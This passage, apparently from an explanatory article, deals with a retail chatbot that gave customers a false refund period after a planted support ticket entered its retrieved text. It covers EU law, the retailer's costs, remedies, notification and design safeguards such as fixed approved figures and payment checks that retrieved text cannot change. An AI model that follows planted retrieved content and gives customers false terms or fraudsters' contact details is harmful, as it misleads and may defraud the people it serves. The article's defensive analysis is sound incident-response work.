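When the false answer is simply a wrong refund period, ordinary law on misleading statements matters more than AI-specific law. The Hamm court applied Germany's Unfair Competition Act and noted that its reading of the Act matched the EU directive on unfair commercial practices, so consumer groups elsewhere in the EU could try the same argument. They can seek a ban without finding a customer who lost money. The law firm MME (2026) thinks the ruling's principle could extend to other areas, such as false statements about a person under data protection law.

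Two newer EU laws are less relevant than they sound. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help someone who has only lost a refund. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to withstand data poisoning, but a shop's refund assistant wouldn't normally count as high-risk. The Act also uses "data poisoning" to mean tampering with training data, and a planted ticket doesn't change that data.

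### What the false answers could cost

Suppose the retailer's assistant answers 10,000 refund questions a month and a planted ticket performs exactly as the marker did. If 30% of the customers who get the false period later claim a refund because of it, and each claim costs the retailer $60, then

10,000 × 0.045 = 450 false answers

450 × 0.30 = 135 claims

135 × $60 = $8,100 a month

The marker test gave a range for the 4.5%, and the cost moves with it:

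| Share of false answers | False answers a month | Claims | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 240 | 72 | $4,320 |
| 4.5% | 450 | 135 | $8,100 |
| 8.3% | 830 | 249 | $14,940 |

The table makes the estimate look more certain than it is, because the range covers only one of the three guesses. Nobody has measured the 30% claim rate. If 10% of the customers claimed, the middle figure would be $2,700, and if 60% did, it would be $16,200. The loss also depends on how long the retailer takes to find the ticket, and would be about $1,900 if that took a week.

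A determined attacker could do much more damage. When the testers in the earlier example put the marker into every prompt, 60% of answers repeated it. At that rate, the same calculation gives 6,000 false answers, 1,800 claims and $108,000 a month.

The calculation also leaves out customers who lose money because of a false answer. If the figure in the ticket had been 14 days, the retailer would have paid no claims, but its customers would have been worse off. The calculation also excludes staff time, lost business and the cost of a dispute. In Moffatt's case, interest and fees added about a quarter to the damages, not counting the hours Air Canada's staff spent on emails and the tribunal.

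### Honour the answer or correct it

The right response depends on when the customer asked and what she did next. This is how it might look for a jacket:

| Customer's situation | What the false answer did | What the retailer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Heard "90 days" on day 10; it is now day 20 | Nothing yet | Correct it at once, while she can still return the jacket |
| Heard "90 days" on day 10; it is now day 45 | Made her miss the real deadline | Honour the 90 days |
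| Heard "90 days" before buying | May have persuaded her to buy | Honour the 90 days |
| First asked on day 60 | Came after the real deadline | Consider a refund anyway, though her legal claim is weak |
| Heard "14 days" on day 20 and gave up | Cost her a refund she had a right to | Contact her and reopen the return |

Writing to customers quickly matters because each day of delay moves some of them from the first row to the second. A short extension for anyone close to the deadline would cost little.

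For small sums, the retailer should honour the false period for everyone who received it. Suppose an employee paid $25 an hour needs 20 minutes to work out which row a claim belongs in. Checking all 135 claims would cost $1,125, while rejecting one in ten would save about $800 and annoy 13 or 14 customers. For something like BMW Toronto's $27,000 car, checking is clearly worth the time.

The retailer needs to confirm that the customer received the answer. Its own logs should show this, so it shouldn't demand a screenshot. Moffatt had one, but most people don't take screenshots when they ask about a jacket. It also helps to set an end date, so that the retailer honours answers given before the correction and applies the 30-day period to everyone who asks later.

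### Whom to tell

The retailer should tell support staff first, since they will be answering the complaints and may have been repeating the false period. It can then email the customers it can identify from its logs, giving the correct period, the date of the wrong answer, and what it will do for them. Many customers will have used the public chat without giving a name, so the retailer should also post a correction in the chat window and on the returns page. A public notice may prompt claims from a few people who never saw the false answer, but the retailer will be able to identify most of those claims as unfounded by checking its logs.

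The retailer needs to tell the assistant's supplier if the supplier's software let the ticket through. It should tell its insurer and lawyer early if many customers are affected or a consumer association has written. A lawyer should review any undertaking the association asks for, because breaching it can lead to a penalty if another planted ticket gets through.

If the false answer gave out a fraudster's phone number, the retailer should warn customers without waiting for the investigation, and tell the police and the banks or card companies involved the same day. A wrong refund period doesn't expose personal data, but a planted instruction might have, so the retailer should check for that before deciding it has no data breach to report.

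### When to switch the assistant off

Suspending the whole assistant is sensible if nobody knows how many subjects are affected, if it has sent customers to a fraudster, or if it can move money. Otherwise the retailer can suspend only the affected subjects.

Even that can be expensive if staff have to take over. At four minutes each, 10,000 refund questions a month would take 667 hours, or nearly $17,000 at $25 an hour, about twice what the false answers cost. A fixed reply is far cheaper. When a customer asks about refunds, the software shows the approved text from the returns policy instead of a model-generated answer. The retailer can set this up within minutes of the first complaint, before it has found the ticket.

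### Answers that shouldn't come from a search

That fixed reply could stay in place after the incident. The retailer sets the refund period as a single figure, so the assistant doesn't need to search 200,000 passages for it. The same is true of everything else in the retailer's registry of approved figures, and of phone numbers and payment details. Software should fill in these details, and the model can word the rest of the reply.

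A person should handle requests that require the company to make a choice, such as a return without a receipt, a goodwill exception or an offer to buy something back.

An assistant that issues refunds needs a check that retrieved text cannot change. The model may request a refund, but the payment software should calculate the days since purchase from the order record and refuse any request after day 30 unless an employee approves it. A planted ticket could still make the assistant promise a 90-day refund window, and the retailer would have an unhappy customer, but it would not pay a late refund until an employee had reviewed the claim.
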